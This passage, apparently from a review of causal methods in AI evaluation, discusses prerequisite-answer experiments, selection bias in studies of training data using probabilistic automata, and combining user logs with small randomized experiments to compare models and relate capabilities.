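Here $Y$ is the outcome of the whole task and $A_i=1$ means supplying the correct answer to step $i$. In one six-step task, supplying the answer to a single step raised the success rate from 0.27 to 0.65, which gives 0.38/0.73, or 0.52. This is a lower bound on the share of failures that the answer turned into successes. If the answer also turned 5% of all attempts from successes into failures, it must have turned 43% from failures into successes, and the share would be 0.43/0.73, or 0.59.

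In that task, supplying the answer to the step where the models scored lowest did not help the most. Across tasks, supplying the best single prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them, though picking the best by its measured effect may have inflated this figure slightly. In one group of tasks, with about five prerequisites on average, the best one gave 76% of the gain and the one with the lowest score gave 36%. A low score on an earlier step is therefore a poor guide to how much that step limits the final result.

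### Whether an answer stands in for a skill

The results with incorrect answers are a reason to doubt that the intrinsic score shows what the model would achieve if it had the prerequisite skills. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with incorrect answers than with none.

Suppose that an unaided model always works through the earlier steps and gets them right with probability $p$, and that supplied answers simply replace its own. Its natural score would then be

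$$\text{natural}=p\times\text{intrinsic}+(1-p)\times\text{resilience}$$

If the supplied text only replaced the model's own answers, this score would be an average of the other two and could not be lower than both. It was lower than both for most models on cognitive tasks, so the text must have had some other effect as well. It may have shown the model which steps to take, which may also account for part of the gain from correct answers. Giving the model the list of questions without answers would show how large that part is.

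The wrong answers may also have been unusually harmless, because Hu and colleagues drew them at random from the possible answers. A random wrong answer may be easier for a model to ignore than a plausible mistake of its own. The correct answers had a further advantage when they were locations, because the researchers marked the relevant objects or paths on the image, whereas they gave incorrect answers only as text.

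Having a skill also differs in practice from being given the answer. A model trained to judge camera viewpoints would still make some mistakes, and it would have to recognise when the viewpoint matters. The training might also improve or damage other spatial abilities. The intrinsic score is therefore best read as the effect of perfect information about the earlier steps.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in research on AI agents, where a "skill" is often a written procedure that the agent can load. A skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never loads it. Comparing runs where the agent loaded a skill with runs where it did not also fails to isolate the skill's effect, because the agent chose when to load it. In one study that Zhang reviews, this comparison made skills look helpful, but running the same tasks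 with and without them suggested they did harm.

### Selecting training data and changing it

The same issue of choice arises with training data. To learn how much mathematical text a model needs, a researcher could compare existing models whose developers used different amounts, or train new models with amounts the researcher sets. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a setting simple enough to control.

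The researchers generated artificial text with probabilistic automata, simple machines that move at random between a fixed set of states and usually write a symbol at each move. They trained small neural networks on the text and measured how far each network's predictions differed from the machine's probabilities. They wanted to know how this error depends on how often a particular symbol or state occurs in the training data.

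Let $a$ be the machine, $M$ the network's error, and $\mathcal P$ the set of datasets with a given number of occurrences. Selecting datasets that happen to have that number gives

$$E[M\mid D\in\mathcal P]=\sum_a E[M\mid a,\,D\in\mathcal P]\;P(a\mid D\in\mathcal P)$$

while making every machine produce such a dataset gives

$$E[M\mid do(D\in\mathcal P)]=\sum_a E[M\mid a,\,D\in\mathcal P]\;P(a)$$

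The two sums differ only in the weights they give the same errors. Selection gives more weight to machines that tend to produce the chosen number.

For example, suppose that half of the machines are simple and half are complex, and that simple machines write the symbol less often. They supply 90% of the datasets with few occurrences and 10% of those with many:

| | Few occurrences | Many occurrences |
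|---|---|---|
| Error for simple machines | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Error for complex machines | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average over selected datasets | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Average when every machine has the same number | 0.60 | 0.40 |

More occurrences reduce the error for both kinds of machine, yet in the selected datasets they appear to increase it.

Waiting for each machine to produce a chosen number of occurrences would usually take far too long, so Snæbjarnarson and colleagues imposed the number. For every state, they calculated the probability that the rest of a string would contain zero, one, two or more further occurrences. They used these probabilities to decide how many occurrences each string should have, and then to steer each step towards that number without otherwise changing the machine's relative probabilities.

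They tried this with randomly built 50-state machines, using 952 for the selected datasets and 97 of those for the imposed ones. When they imposed the number of times a symbol occurred, the error fell as that number rose. In the selected datasets, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. The machines that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, as in the example above.

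The bias persisted when they used a single 40-state machine and varied only its probabilities. At three of the eight states they examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about ten or more when there were few occurrences. At another state, the two curves ran nearly parallel. No single correction would have removed the bias at every state. The imposed estimates used only ten sets of probabilities, compared with 400 for the selected ones, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

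Setting the number of visits to a state doesn't hold the rest of the data constant. If the state lies on a loop, strings that visit it more often will usually be longer, so the experiment measures the combined effect of more visits and longer strings. This would be a greater problem with natural text, because adding mathematics to a training set also adds formal notation and careful argument. Researchers would also need labels to identify the mathematical passages.

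### Adding a small experiment to large logs

Retraining models is expensive, so researchers want to combine a few experiments with the large logs they already have. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), which shares two authors with the leaderboard study, shows how to do this for the different problem of finding which model serves users best when users have chosen their own models.

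Suppose that half of all readers prefer short summaries. They rate a short one 0.9 and a long one 0.5, while the other readers rate them 0.3 and 0.9. Averaged over all readers, a short summary gets 0.6 and a long one 0.7. Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 20%, so if every reader rated both models, A would average 0.62 and B 0.68. But if everyone who prefers short summaries chooses A and everyone else chooses B, the average ratings in the logs will be 0.82 for A and 0.78 for B, and A will look better than B even though it is worse for readers overall.

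The proposed method uses a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored requests. For a request $x$ and an output $m$, the experiment gives the average rating $Y$:

$$r^*(x,m)=E[Y\mid X=x,\,M=m,\,\text{experiment}]$$

The simulator shows which outputs model $a$ would produce, and averaging their ratings gives the model's value:

$$q(x,a)=E_{M\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big]$$

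In the example, the experiment supplies the ratings of 0.6 and 0.7, and the simulator supplies the shares of 80% and 20%. Weighting the ratings by these shares gives 0.62 for model A and 0.68 for model B, without using the logs.

The experiment's ratings are unbiased because users did not choose their models. The output depends only on the request and the model, so among users who made the same request, those who received a short summary have the same mix of tastes as everyone else. In the logs, 80% of the people who received a short summary had chosen A because they like short summaries, so the average rating for a short summary would be 0.78 instead of 0.60. Collecting more logs would make the 0.78 estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

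In a large enough experiment, averaging each model's ratings could identify its value without the simulator. The simulator extracts more information from a small experiment, because a rating for one model's short summary also helps to value a similar summary from any other model.

The logs can still reduce random error. For example, a researcher can fit a rough prediction of ratings to the logs and then use the experiment to correct it, which takes less data if the correction is simple. Jin and Syrgkanis tried several such methods on 48 news articles and 20 models. They measured regret, the average loss in score from recommending a model other than the best one for each article:

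| Log entries | Experimental ratings | Regret with the experiment alone | Lowest regret using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The logs seem to help with 20 experimental ratings and to make no real difference with 200. But the regret of the method that uses only the experiment also changes with the number of logs, from 0.0170 to 0.0140, when it should not depend on them. This change must come from chance or some detail of the set-up, and it is nearly as large as the gains from using logs.

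The benchmark was also a mild test of confounding, since using the logs alone gave a regret of 0.0128 or 0.0123, close to the best results. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the logs and the experiment by resampling stored summaries under rules they chose, so the method has not yet been tested on real users' choices.

### From choosing models to relating capabilities

The method depends on five assumptions, and some of them are much harder to satisfy when the question is whether one capability affects another:

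| Assumption | When comparing models for users | When relating two capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The experiment assigns models to users at random | Researchers can assign training at random, but not a capability |
| Valid simulation | Rerunning a model gives the outputs users would get, and the experiment includes similar ones | Researchers can rerun a model they have trained, but not one that nobody has made |
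| Consistent scoring | The same user would rate the same output alike in the logs, the experiment and later use | Every model needs the same harness and grader |
| No hidden influence on the output | A user's unrecorded traits do not affect the output once the request and model are fixed | Unrecorded differences between models must not affect the first capability once the training is fixed |
| Same population | The experiment's requests represent those of interest | The models in the experiment represent those of interest |

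The fourth assumption fails for long conversations because a user's tastes influence the later messages and therefore the later outputs. It fails even more readily for capabilities, since the same training can improve one base model much more than another.

The method also assumes that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output, which is on record. The corresponding assumption for capabilities is that training affects capability B only by changing capability A. Let $R=1$ for models that researchers randomly assign to training in A, and $R=0$ for models that receive unrelated training. If the assumption holds and the relation is linear, the effect of A on B is

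$$\frac{E[B\mid R=1]-E[B\mid R=0]}{E[A\mid R=1]-E[A\mid R=0]}$$

If A rises by 20 points and B by 5, the effect is 0.25 points of B for each point of A. The ratio would be too high if the training also raised B in some other way. For example, instruction training might raise B by teaching a model to finish its solutions. Raising A by several unrelated methods would help check this, because their side effects are unlikely to produce the same ratio each time.

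Leaderboard data could reduce the number of models such an experiment needs. Suppose existing scores predict how well each model will do on B after training, with a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting the predictions removes 64% of the variance between models, so the experiment needs only about 36% as many models for the same precision. The prediction need not be causal. If the leaderboard correlations are misleading, the experiment loses some precision, but random assignment still keeps the comparison unbiased.
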